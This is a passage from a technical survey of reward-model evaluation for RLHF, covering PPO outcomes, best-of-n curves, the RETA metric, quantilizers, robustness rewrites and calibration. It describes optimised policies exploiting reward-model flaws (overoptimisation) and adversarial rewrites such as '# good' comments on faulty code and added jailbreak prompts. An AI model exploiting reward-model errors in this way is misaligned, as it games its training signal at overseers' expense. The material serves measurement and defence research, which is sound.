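If distance from the reference policy is the problem, a KL penalty should make PPO's results easier to predict. Wen and colleagues found some support for this. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the drop ratio was 0.484 without a penalty, 0.669 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.627 with a penalty of 0.10. But the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.516 to 0.375, so the most accurate reward model became less likely to give the best policy. The team attributes this to a strong penalty limiting how much any policy can improve, which gives chance more influence over which one ranks first.

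These figures should be treated with caution because the main experiment gave a correlation of 0.610 for what should be the same setting without a penalty, and the paper doesn't explain the difference of 0.13. That difference is larger than most of the effects of test design described above.

The size of the gaps between scores also affects PPO, but not accuracy or best-of-n.

A PPO result depends on the training settings and the random seed as well as the reward model, whereas a best-of-n result depends only on the reward model once the sampled responses are fixed. Wang and colleagues trained with a relative of PPO and used the same 7-billion-parameter reward model throughout. They changed how they averaged the training loss and then limited the range of the rewards. The two changes extended stable training from 350 steps to 950 and raised the ArenaHard score from 46.6 to 50.8. No test of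 the reward model could have predicted that gain, because the reward model was the same in every run.

Sometimes the trained policies also differ too little for ranking accuracy to predict much. The nine well-matched reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment differed by 19 points on RewardBench 2, yet the policies trained with them finished within 1.2 points of one another. Scores and results were almost uncorrelated among these nine, but a developer could have used any of them with little loss. A developer who compared reward models of different lineages and picked the highest-scoring one, however, would have lost about 6 points of policy performance.

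## Reliability among the highest-scored responses

Ranking accuracy gives every comparison the same weight, but optimisation moves a policy towards the responses the reward model scores highest. Errors among those responses should therefore do more damage than errors elsewhere, and several metrics use only the top of the ranking.

### Why errors at the top cost more

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derived a formula for how much each part of the ranking matters. They assume that the gold rewards of the reference policy's responses are uniform between 0 and 1, so a response's gold reward is also the share of responses it beats. They also assume that the proxy score depends only on the gold reward and has the same uniform distribution. Under a KL penalty β, the best policy then has an average gold reward of

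∫₀¹ g(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)),

where g(u) is the gold reward of a response with proxy score u. The weight e^(u/β) rises steeply with the proxy score. At β = 0.1, a response at the very top weighs about 148 times as much as one in the middle. The KL divergence depends only on β, so the formula compares reward models at the same distance from the reference policy.

Suppose that one reward model ranks the worse half of the responses in reverse order and makes no other mistakes, while another does the same with the better half. Each misjudges a pair only when both responses come from the reversed half, which happens a quarter of the time, so both have a ranking accuracy of 75%. The formula gives these average gold rewards:

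| β | KL (nats) | Perfect ranking | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

Reversing the ranking of the worse half of responses soon makes no difference to gold reward. Reversing the better half causes gold reward to peak at about 0.63 and then fall back towards 0.5, the reference policy's average. In Zhang and colleagues' own calculations, a reward model that ranked only the best 10% of responses correctly came close to the optimum at moderate KL divergence.

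They conclude that accuracy among high-quality responses is what matters, but the weight in the formula depends on the proxy score. A terrible response that the reward model ranks first gets the full weight. A test of reliability among the highest-scored responses should therefore start from the responses that the reward model scores highest, whatever their true quality.

Their experiment supports the general idea. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then revised it after comparing two responses from either a strong model or a weaker one. Revising with the strong pair gave higher accuracy on pairs of good responses (45.8% against 42.2%, counting ties as errors) but lower accuracy on pairs of poorer ones (66.7% against 67.9%). Reinforcement learning with the strong-pair rubrics produced the better policy on all four prompt sets. Accuracy on good responses didn't perfectly predict policy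 quality, because a more varied set of strong pairs lowered that accuracy from 49.2% to 47.9% but still improved the policy on all four sets. GPT-4.1 also judged the final policies, a deliberate choice so that the rubrics and the gold standard came from the same model.

### The best-of-n curve

The best-of-n curve directly tests the top of the ranking by plotting the average oracle score of the selected response against n.

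The tester doesn't need new responses for every n. It is enough to label N responses to each prompt once and sort them by proxy score. The response in position j is the best of a random group of n with probability

C(N − j, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The curve at n is the sum of the oracle scores weighted by these probabilities.

In this example, a reward model ranks eight responses to one prompt by proxy score. From the highest-ranked response to the lowest, their oracle scores are 7, 9, 6, 8, 5, 4, 3 and 6. The table shows the average oracle scores of the responses with the highest and second-highest proxy scores in a group.

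| n | Best of n | Second best of n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | – |
| 2 | 6.82 | 5.18 |
| 4 | 7.46 | 6.84 |
| 8 | 7.00 | 9.00 |

The best-of-n curve falls between n = 4 and n = 8, which looks like overoptimisation, while the second-best curve rises sharply. At n = 8, each curve is based on a single response.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem with ten real reward models, whose second-best curves differed greatly from their best-of-n curves. They argue that the measure is too unstable for judging reward models if it changes this much when the tester uses the second-ranked response instead of the first.

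This is a good objection to estimating the curve from little data, but a weaker one to the curve itself. Best-of-n returns only the top response, so the curve measures what a developer who uses best-of-n will get. The noise comes from the small number of labels. With 100 prompts, the curve's value at n = N depends on 100 oracle scores. If scores vary within a prompt with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error is 0.15. Averaging the top 64 responses to each prompt uses 6,400 scores and could reduce the standard error to about 0.02. But if the reward model is especially bad at choosing the top response, averaging over 64 responses will mostly hide that.

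### How RETA is defined

Chen and colleagues' alternative is RETA, short for "reliable at η". It is the average oracle score of the top fraction η of responses by proxy score, divided by the average over all responses to that prompt and then averaged over prompts:

RETA(η) = average over prompts of E[J(y) | r(y) ≥ t] / E[J(y)]

Here J is the oracle score, r is the proxy score and t is the threshold that a fraction η of the reference policy's responses reach. A value of 1 means the selection is no better than random.

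In the example, the top quarter contains the responses with oracle scores 7 and 9. Their average is 8 and the average of all eight responses is 6, so RETA(1/4) = 8/6 = 1.33. Swapping the ranks of these two responses would not affect this value, but it would raise the best-of-8 result from 7 to 9. Ranking by oracle score would put the responses scored 9 and 8 in the top quarter, so the highest possible value is 8.5/6 = 1.42.

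| η | RETA | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1/4 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 1/8 | 1.17 | 1.50 |

Chen and colleagues define RETA for a finite sample and prove that, as the sample grows, its value converges to the formula above if the oracle's scores are bounded and the threshold is continuous at the given η. The proof uses the fact that the sample's cut-off for the top fraction approaches the true cut-off. RETA at a fixed η is therefore a property of the reward model, the reference policy and the oracle, and a larger sample only improves the estimate. The best-of-n curve, by contrast, depends on increasingly rare responses as n grows.

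Division by the prompt's average, called the normaliser, is meant to reduce the influence of the choice of prompts. This was tested using perplexity, which is high when the reference policy gave its own responses low probability. Without the normaliser, the metric fell as perplexity rose, and adding it made the curves flatter.

A drawback of RETA is that it depends on where the oracle's scale starts. Adding 10 to every oracle score in the example changes RETA(1/4) from 1.33 to 18/16 = 1.125, although no response has become better or worse relative to another. The shift can also change which reward model has the higher RETA. Suppose responses average 3 on a hard prompt and 8 on an easy one. Reward model P gains 1 point on the hard prompt and nothing on the easy one, while Q gains 2 points on the easy prompt and nothing on the hard one. P has the higher RETA, at 1.167 compared with 1.125 for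 Q. After adding 10 to all scores, Q has the higher RETA, at 1.056 compared with 1.038 for P.

RETA values are therefore not comparable between oracles with different scales, and RETA is undefined if the gold reward averages zero, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Dividing the gain by the oracle's gain would avoid both problems. In the example, this gives (8 − 6)/(8.5 − 6) = 0.8 on either scale, but the ratio becomes unstable when a prompt's responses are all about equally good.

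### From labelled responses to an estimate

To build their main benchmark, Chen and colleagues started with the 2,345 test examples in Anthropic-Helpful, a public dataset of dialogues with human preferences. They used only the helpfulness part because they wanted to measure one quality at a time, and they chose the test split because the reward models had not seen its prompts.

They picked 100 varied prompts from these. An OpenAI embedding model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts with similar content. They then sampled with a determinantal point process, which makes the probability of picking a set proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix. For two prompts with similarity s (where identical prompts have s = 1), the determinant is 1 − s². This is 0.19 when s = 0.9 and 0.99 when s = 0.1, so the method rarely picks two near-duplicates.

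Chen and colleagues used Llama2-7B-Chat as the reference policy and generated N = 256 responses to each prompt. They wanted varied responses that were good enough to be worth ranking, and the version of the model without chat training had difficulty writing good ones. GPT-4 compared each response with a reference answer and scored it from 1 to 10, and the oracle score is the average of ten such scores. The researchers chose GPT-4 over human annotators because it costs less and is more consistent.

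The total of $199.30 comes to about 0.8 cents for each of the 25,600 labels. The paper estimates that the same labels would have cost $61.40 from Claude 3 Sonnet and $10.00 from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Chen and colleagues estimate RETA(1/4) by drawing many random groups of n responses from the 256, keeping the top quarter of each group and averaging the results. The more obvious method would be to average the top 64 of the 256. They use every n from 121 to 201 (between 3N^(2/3) and 5N^(2/3) for N = 256), with 200 groups for each n.

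The range of group sizes is a compromise between bias and instability. Small groups give biased estimates because their cut-offs differ from the true one. In the eight-response example, the top quarter of a group of four is its single best response, which gives 7.46/6 = 1.24 instead of 1.33. With groups of nearly 256, there is in effect only one sample to average, and the paper's estimates sometimes became unstable above n = 250. The exponent 2/3 comes from a statistical result on resampling estimates of quantiles, and the constants 3 and 5 were chosen by experiment. Resampling makes the estimate smoother but adds no information, since every group reuses the same 256 labels.

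### What ten reward models scored

Chen and colleagues tested five public reward models and five of their own. RMv1, RMv2 and RMv3 were trained on the same set of about 43,000 comparisons, with different training settings. RMEns combines the scores of these three models, an approach similar to Coste and colleagues' ensembles. RM5H averages the scores of five output layers on one network. Each training step updates only two of the five layers, chosen at random.

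In the table, test accuracy is agreement with the human labels in Anthropic-Helpful. The share of the oracle's gain is (RETA − 1) divided by the same quantity for the oracle. For the win rate, GPT-4 compared each of the reward model's top 64 responses with its own answer.

| Reward model | Test accuracy | RETA(1/4) | Share of oracle's gain | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 1.184 | 100% | 52.9% |
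| Starling-7B | 70.6% | 1.063 | 34% | 32.9% |
| Deberta-0.3B | 71.7% | 1.061 | 33% | 30.6% |
| RMv1-7B | 75.0% | 1.057 | 31% | 30.8% |
| RM5H-7B | 74.3% | 1.056 | 31% | 30.0% |
| RMEns-3x7B | 74.8% | 1.056 | 30% | 30.5% |
| RMv3-7B | 71.5% | 1.055 | 30% | 30.0% |
| RMv2-7B | 74.7% | 1.054 | 29% | 30.5% |
| Ziya-7B | 65.7% | 1.039 | 21% | 27.6% |
| RAFT-3B | 83.3% | 1.036 | 20% | 27.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63.2% | 1.032 | 18% | 27.1% |

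Even Starling-7B achieved only about a third of the gain available from choosing the top quarter. Seven models scored 1.054 or above and three scored 1.039 or below, and the differences among the top seven are tiny. If a prompt's responses averaged 7, for example, Starling-7B and Deberta-0.3B would differ by about 0.01 points on the ten-point scale.

RAFT-3B has by far the highest test accuracy but the second-lowest RETA. Chen and colleagues suspect that test data leaked into its training, which test accuracy alone could not reveal. However, test accuracy is based on human choices between the dataset's own responses, while RETA is based on GPT-4's scores for Llama's responses. RAFT-3B may have learned the dataset's preferences very well without that helping it predict GPT-4's scores. On new pairs of Llama responses labelled by GPT-4, its accuracy was 60.8% for training prompts and 42.8% for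 test prompts.

RAFT-3B's reported pairwise accuracy of 42.8% is strange, and the pairwise accuracy column deserves some caution. The model apparently ranked pairs of responses worse than chance, yet its top half of those same responses contained 67.8% of GPT-4's top quarter, when random scoring would give 50%. Ziya-7B did about as well at finding the top quarter, and its pairwise accuracy was 72.0%.

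### Hit rate, NDCG and mean reciprocal rank

Chen and colleagues also tried three measures from search and recommendation. One of these, hit rate, is the share of correct answers that the reward model places in its own top n, where the correct answers are the oracle's top quarter. In the eight-response example, the oracle's top two are the 9 and the 8 and the reward model's top two are the 7 and the 9, so the hit rate at 2 is 50%. Among the ten reward models, the hit rate at 64 ranged from 35.9% to 46.0%, compared with 25% for random scoring. Chen and colleagues object that hit rate separates reward models poorly and ignores the order within the oracle's top quarter.

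They apply the other two metrics only to the response the reward model ranks first. If the oracle ranks that response k-th, mean reciprocal rank averages 1/k over prompts, and normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) averages 1/log₂(1 + k). In the example, the oracle ranks the reward model's top response third, which gives 1/3 and 1/2. The oracle ranks the reward model's second choice first, so using that response instead would give 1 on both metrics.

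The experiment also showed this instability. By mean reciprocal rank, RM5H came ninth of ten when judged on its first choices but second when judged on its second choices, while RMEns dropped from second to sixth. Starling-7B came first every time.

The same results show that the oracle often gives its two best responses equal scores. If the two never tied, the oracle's ranking of its own second choices would have a mean reciprocal rank of exactly 0.5. The published value is 0.725, which means that they tied on 45 of the 100 prompts. That share also reproduces the published NDCG of 0.797. So GPT-4's scores don't separate the two best responses on nearly half the prompts, and a metric based only on first place depends heavily on distinctions that those scores make poorly. This is a better reason to average over more responses than instability alone.

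Starling-7B's accuracy on random pairs of Llama responses was about 77%. If its errors were independent normal noise, the formula from the previous section would give it 76% of the oracle's gain for any η, but it achieved only 34%. Accuracy on random pairs evidently overstates how well Starling-7B selects good responses, though ties caused by GPT-4's coarse scores may also explain some of the shortfall.

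### What the win rate confirms

As evidence that RETA works, Chen and colleagues point to its agreement with the win rate. Ranking the ten reward models by each measure in their results gives these correlations:

| Measure | Spearman correlation with win rate |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on one pair of Llama responses per training prompt | 0.94 |
| RETA(1/4) | 0.90 |
| Hit rate at 64 | 0.90 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.72 |
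| Accuracy on all pairs of the labelled responses | 0.71 |
| NDCG | 0.68 |
| Test accuracy with human labels | 0.21 |

RETA and hit rate agree with the win rate equally well, and both do far better than test accuracy. Plain ranking accuracy does slightly better than either if the pairs come from the reference policy, GPT-4 labels them and there are enough prompts. Chen and colleagues accept that this version of accuracy is adequate but object to its cost, since labelling the pairs cost about $335, or 1.68 times as much as their whole benchmark. They did not test whether fewer pairs would be enough. Small differences between these correlations are not meaningful, because there were ten reward models and several were almost equal.

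The win rate is also a weak check on RETA(1/4), because it covers the same 64 responses to each prompt and GPT-4 judges both. Chen and colleagues describe it as a variant of RETA that scores each response as a win, draw or loss. The agreement between the two metrics shows that the ranking of reward models doesn't depend much on the form of GPT-4's judgments, but it cannot show that people would agree with those judgments.

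Using checkable answers would remove the dependence on GPT-4's judgment. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, reports that PPE has 81,760 responses with verifiable correctness labels. This is more than three times as many as Chen and colleagues labelled, though PPE has only 32 per prompt.

### Reading a RETA curve

Plotting RETA against η gives the RETA curve. If a reward model orders good responses correctly, the curve rises as η shrinks, because a stricter selection leaves better responses. If the curve falls as η shrinks, the responses the reward model scores highest are worse than those scored just below them. In the eight-response example, RETA rises to 1.33 at η = 1/4 and drops to 1.17 at η = 1/8.

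The curves of Deberta-0.3B, RM5H and Ziya-7B, among the ten reward models, began to fall as η approached zero. Deberta-0.3B was better than Starling-7B for η above about 1/3 and worse below it. Deberta-0.3B, the smaller model, could separate good responses from bad ones but was less able to identify the best of the good ones.

A falling curve can occur even if the reward model is right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which gold scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for responses with gold scores outside the range −1 to 1, and within that range it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. The top quarter by proxy score has an average gold score of about 0.72. For the top 1/32 the average is only about 0.31, because most of the highest scores now belong to middling responses with lucky noise. (Kwa and colleagues say that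 the average goes to 0 as selection becomes stricter. With normal noise it eventually climbs back towards 1, the upper edge of the noisy range, but only at thresholds that very few responses reach.)

Chen and colleagues suggest using the curve to decide how strictly to select. If it peaks at η = 1/8, for instance, the developer should draw a response at random from the top eighth instead of always taking the highest-scored one. AI safety researchers had already studied this rule as a way to limit the damage from a flawed objective. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called a system that follows it a quantilizer, so RETA(η) is a quantilizer's average oracle score relative to random choice. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her main guarantee. Sampling from the top fraction η makes no response more than 1/η times as likely as it was under the reference policy,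 so the expected harm is at most 1/η times as high. This holds for any reward model, but the protection it gives depends on how safe the reference policy is. With η = 1/8, a fault could still occur at up to eight times its original rate, which matters if the fault is harmful enough.

Chen and colleagues warn that the estimates become noisier as the fraction η falls. The top 1/32 of 256 responses, for example, contains only eight. A developer who picks the peak of a noisy curve will sometimes pick a chance fluctuation.

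The curves gave mixed evidence on combining reward models. RM5H did better than RMv3, which had the same training settings but a single output layer, when η was 1/32 or higher, and worse when η was lower. The extra output layers therefore seem to have helped with ordinary selection but not with selection among the very highest-scored responses. RMEns stayed close to the best of its three members throughout the curve, which is useful if a developer doesn't know in advance which member is best. At η = 1/4, however, its value of 1.0555 was barely above the members' average of 1.0551.

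Neither approach helped on a second benchmark of two-turn conversations, built from 20 prompt sets at a cost of $64. Several reward models did no better than random selection, and some did worse. Ziya-7B ranked second, up from eighth on the first benchmark. The sample is small, but the change in ranking is a reason to doubt that a RETA value is a general property of a reward model.

### How far the top quarter is from an optimised policy

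Selecting from the top quarter of responses (η = 1/4) is mild optimisation. It makes the selected responses 1/η times as likely as before and removes the rest, so the KL divergence from the reference policy is ln(1/η).

| η | KL (nats) | Best-of-n with the same KL | Responses in the top fraction of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.39 | n ≈ 10 | 64 |
| 1/32 | 3.47 | n ≈ 86 | 8 |
| 1/256 | 5.55 | n ≈ 700 | 1 |

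Gao and colleagues followed best-of-n to about 10 nats, and reinforcement learning went much further before gold reward fell. RETA(1/4) therefore measures mainly how fast gold reward rises at first, not when it peaks. For example, the best-of-n curves for the two invented reward models in the section on overoptimisation give gold rewards of 1.00 for C and 0.60 for D at 1.39 nats. A test at that distance would strongly favour C, although D gives the better policy at 9 nats.

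Rare faults are even easier to miss. In the first section's example, one response in a thousand is bad but has a quirk that earns it the highest proxy score. These quirky responses make up 0.4% of the top quarter. If their oracle score is 1, the other responses in that quarter average 8, and all responses average 6, the fault lowers RETA(1/4) only from 1.333 to 1.329. Yet best-of-1,000 would return a quirky response on most prompts.

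A smaller η would detect such a fault, but the number of responses needed grows quickly as η shrinks. At 10 nats, the top fraction contains about one response in 22,000. The tester could label just the top-scored responses, but these differ between reward models, so the labels would no longer be reusable.

Changing the reference policy is more practical. Chen and colleagues say it could be a model that has already been through RLHF, and for reinforcement learning they suggest the policy the developer is about to train. A team could also recompute RETA on responses from a training checkpoint to see whether the reward model still selects well among what the policy now produces. The team would need to start the training run first and collect new labels each time.

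It is still unknown whether RETA predicts the outcome of reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues left the question for later work because answering it would require extensive experiments. Frick and colleagues ran such experiments for their twelve metrics, but no one seems to have run comparable ones for RETA. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure the top of a ranking in other ways. *RMGAP* (2026) uses best-of-n accuracy, as RMB does, with four responses per prompt. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) applies NDCG to a ranking of reward models instead of responses, so a benchmark scores higher for identifying the reward models that lead to the best policies.

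Wen and colleagues' experiment with ten reward models is the nearest thing to a test of RETA. One of their metrics, the gain from best-of-5, is close to an unnormalised RETA at η = 1/5 estimated from groups of five. It predicted the results of best-of-n and PPO about as well as ranking accuracy on the same responses did, so looking only at the top fifth gave no measurable advantage in that experiment.

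## Reliability on unfamiliar inputs, and whether a reward model signals its own errors

Every metric so far describes a reward model only on the prompts and responses in the test set. In practice, the reward model will also score requests that nobody tested, answers from language models that its developers never saw, and answers that optimisation has steered towards its mistakes. Researchers study this by changing the test inputs and measuring how far accuracy falls, or by checking whether low confidence or some other sign indicates when the reward model is likely to be wrong.

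### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

New prompts may differ from the training data in subject, language or phrasing. A tester can measure their effect alone by changing the prompts and taking responses from the same source. The tester can measure the effect of a new response source by keeping the prompts and labeling pairs of responses from another language model. Often several things change at once, as when Chen and colleagues tested RAFT-3B on responses from a new source with labels from a new judge.

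Optimisation also changes the responses, and a tester can measure that effect only by training the policy, then sampling and labelling its responses.

Accuracy on new prompts or new response sources can be a poor guide to accuracy after optimisation. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses to familiar prompts have a flaw that makes them worse than all the others, but the reward model scores them 5 points higher. The other responses all score about the same, and the reward model misranks a pair only when exactly one response has the flaw. The flaw is twice as common on new prompts, but optimisation with a KL penalty of β = 1 multiplies the odds of a flawed response by e⁵, or about 148.

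| Responses in the test | Share with the flaw | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, familiar prompts | 1% | 98% |
| Reference policy, new prompts | 2% | 96% |
| Optimised policy, familiar prompts | 60% | 52% |

Moving to new prompts costs 2 points of accuracy and optimisation costs 46, because only optimisation seeks the flaw out.

### Translated prompts and responses

In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) used translation to test the effects of unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project ranked 72.3% of pairs of English summaries correctly. When they translated the text into French, Spanish and German, average accuracy across the three languages fell to 70.3% with only the prompts translated, 65.7% with only the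 responses translated and 64.4% with both.

The reward model was much less sensitive to the prompt than to the response. LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, and even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected. This is a concern because the prompt contained the text to be summarised. A reward model that can rank summaries without a readable source is probably scoring them largely on how they read. The experiment covered one small model and one task, and machine translation may have blurred some differences between the summaries.

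*Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested many more changes, 69 in all. Reward models built on LLaMA performed well under extreme changes of subject matter or task, partly because they preferred text to which a language model assigns high probability, and such text is often better. They often failed when the prompt offered "$100" for a wrong answer. Several methods improved on standard fine-tuning, but they still did little better than chance, or worse, on 6 of 15 changes.

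### Worst-group accuracy

An average over all test pairs can hide failures like those. Worst-group accuracy divides the pairs into groups, such as languages or subjects, and reports the lowest accuracy of any group:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct pairs in g) / (all pairs in g)

The table compares two invented reward models on 1,000 pairs.

| Group | Pairs | Reward model E | Reward model F |
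|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 600 | 92% | 86% |
| Mathematics | 250 | 88% | 84% |
| Programming | 100 | 85% | 83% |
| Medical advice | 50 | 46% | 80% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 88.0% | 84.9% |
| Worst group | | 46% | 80% |

A developer who looked only at the overall figure would choose E, which does worse than chance on medical advice. Weighting the four groups equally would also reveal the problem in this case, since E would average 78% and F 83%. With forty groups, though, a failure in one would barely change that average either.

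Worst-group accuracy is noisy because it depends on a single group. With 50 pairs, the standard error of E's medical result is about 7 points. Taking the minimum also biases the figure downwards. If a reward model had a true accuracy of 85% in each of twenty groups of 50 pairs, its lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 75%. Scores for two reward models are comparable only if the testers used the same groups with the same numbers of pairs. No score can reveal a failure in a group that nobody defined.

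### Rewriting a test without changing its answer

Testers can create unfamiliar inputs by rewriting an existing benchmark. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to RewardBench that should not change which response is better.

| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Controlled, using fixed templates | Put ten quotation marks around the text; add spaces around punctuation; place the preferred response before the prompt with an instruction to ignore it |
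| Naturalistic | Paraphrase with a language model; translate into Spanish and back; add typing errors; delete a word |
| Specific to a subject | Shorten a program's variable names; swap the format of two mathematical answers; add a jailbreak prompt to a harmful request |

They applied the same change to both responses wherever they could. Adding quotation marks might justify lowering a response's score, but adding them to both responses shouldn't change the ranking. Some transformations were deliberately adversarial. In one, they added the comment "# bad" to every line of a correct program and "# good" to every line of a faulty one.

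A test of seven single-number reward models and three generative ones, all near the top of RewardBench, found that both kinds lost accuracy when the inputs were transformed. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Accuracy often fell below 50% under the more adversarial changes, but natural changes such as paraphrases also caused large drops. The single-number model with the best original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

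One of the changes exposed a fault in RewardBench. In every mathematics pair, the correct solution put its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one put it under a heading. Swapping the formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so part of its original score had evidently come from recognising the box.

The accuracy drop that Wu and colleagues report understates how many rankings change. Suppose a reward model ranks 900 of 1,000 pairs correctly before rewriting and 850 afterwards. The drop is 5 points. Perhaps 50 correct rankings became wrong and nothing else changed, or perhaps 150 became wrong and all 100 wrong ones became right. A consistency score distinguishes these cases by counting the pairs whose ranking stays the same:

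consistency = (pairs ranked the same way before and after rewriting) / (all pairs)

The consistency score is 95% in one case and 75% in the other. A reward model can be consistently wrong, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

Optimising a policy against a reward model can also exploit the model's sensitivity to wording. If rephrasing an answer changes its score at random with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of 16 phrasings scores on average about 0.9 above their mean. A bad answer that normally scores 0.7 below a good one would then usually score higher if the policy tried 16 phrasings of the bad answer and only one of the good.

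### Does robust training give better policies?

Wu and colleagues tried to remove this sensitivity by training. They had a language model paraphrase every response in a set of human-scored answers, and they penalised the reward model for scoring the two versions differently:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Here s is the human score, y′ is the paraphrase of y, and α, set to 10, controls the penalty's strength. The table compares this regularised reward model with one trained in the standard way on the same data.

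| RewardBench section | Standard: original | Standard: rewritten | Regularised: original | Regularised: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The drop in accuracy from original to rewritten pairs shrank in all four sections. In Chat Hard it roughly halved, from 16.6 points to 8.7, but about half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs rather than higher accuracy on the rewritten ones. In Safety, accuracy fell on both, and the drop shrank only because accuracy fell more on the original pairs. A model can show a small drop because its accuracy on the original pairs is low, so accuracy on the rewritten pairs is the better figure to compare.

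Training on paraphrases helped mostly with transformations other than paraphrasing. In Reasoning, the average drop under those other transformations fell from 21.9 points to 16.6, while the drop under paraphrasing rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5.

The team then used both reward models to choose the best of 64 responses, and to fine-tune a policy on responses chosen that way. A language-model judge preferred the results from the regularised reward model in every setting, with a win rate of up to 59%. The standard model was more accurate in all four sections of the original benchmark, so choosing by that accuracy would have selected the worse model here. The regularised model was more accurate on the rewritten pairs in three of the four sections.

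This is encouraging for reWordBench as a reliability metric, but the comparison involved only two reward models. The judge was also the language model that had written the training paraphrases, so overlapping preferences may have helped the regularised reward model. Neither optimisation method goes as far from the reference policy as a long reinforcement-learning run. Other researchers have since adopted the test, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses it to compare training methods on reward models built from Gemma and Qwen.

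### Expected calibration error

A drop in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs would do less harm if the reward model also became less confident. Its confidence in a ranking is the Bradley–Terry probability that the higher-scored response is better. The model is well calibrated if it correctly ranks about 95% of the pairs on which its confidence is 95%, and likewise at every other confidence level.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a reward model departs from this. The tester sorts the pairs into bins by confidence and calculates

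ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of pairs in bin b and n is the total. Here is an example with 100 pairs and two bins.

| Bin | Pairs | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | 60 | 65% | 36 | 60% | 5 points |
| Higher confidence | 40 | 95% | 32 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. The reward model is overconfident in both bins, and more so in the bin where its confidence is close to 1.

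ECE doesn't show how well a reward model ranks responses. A model that assigned tiny random differences in score would have a confidence of about 50% and be right about half the time, so its ECE would be close to zero. Halving every score in the example lowers the confidence in the two bins to about 58% and 81%, which cuts the ECE from 0.09 to about 0.02 if each pair is treated as having its bin's average confidence. The rankings don't change, so best-of-n returns the same responses. This may help explain why Wen and colleagues found almost no link between ECE and the quality of the optimised policy.

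### Confidence on unfamiliar responses

LeVine and colleagues measured ECE in their translation experiment. The last column below gives the reward model's average confidence, calculated as its accuracy plus its ECE, assuming it was overconfident in every bin.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 87% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81% |
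| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 86% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by nearly 7 points but, on this reading, lowered the reward model's confidence by only about 1 point, so its confidence barely reflected the additional errors.

When words were changed at random, calibration was worst on mildly altered responses, where accuracy fell faster than confidence. On severely altered responses, confidence fell as well, and calibration was better than on the original text. LeVine and colleagues didn't test optimised responses, but these may well fall in the range where confidence is most misleading, because optimisation changes a policy gradually and the policy's responses usually remain readable.

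They also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs with an energy score, which they adapted from image classification:

energy = −log(e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂))

High energy is supposed to indicate an unfamiliar pair. When a pair with translated responses was compared with an untranslated pair, the translated pair had higher energy 73% of the time. The figure was 63% when only the prompts were translated and 77% when both prompts and responses were. Chance would be 50%, so energy is a weak detector of unfamiliar pairs.

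The energy score falls as reward scores rise, and optimisation raises reward scores, so responses that exploit the reward model would look more familiar than ordinary ones. The energy score also depends on the arbitrary constant in the reward scores that comparisons can't determine. Adding 10 to both reward scores lowers the energy by 10 without changing the ranking or the confidence.

### Calibration of the RewardBench 2 models

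Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured calibration for choices among four responses. They used the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and left out the Ties prompts, which have several right answers. For each prompt, the four scores give a probability that each response is the best:

P(response i is best) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄))

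Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give probabilities of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Top-1 calibration means that 64% of the responses given a 64% chance of being best are correct. Thies and colleagues grouped the predictions for all prompts and positions into ten bins and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE).

The paper's printed formula divides the raw scores instead of their exponentials. For the scores above, it would give "probabilities" of 100%, 50%, 0% and −50%. Elsewhere the paper treats the outputs of such models as logarithms, so the mistake is probably in the notation, not the calculation.

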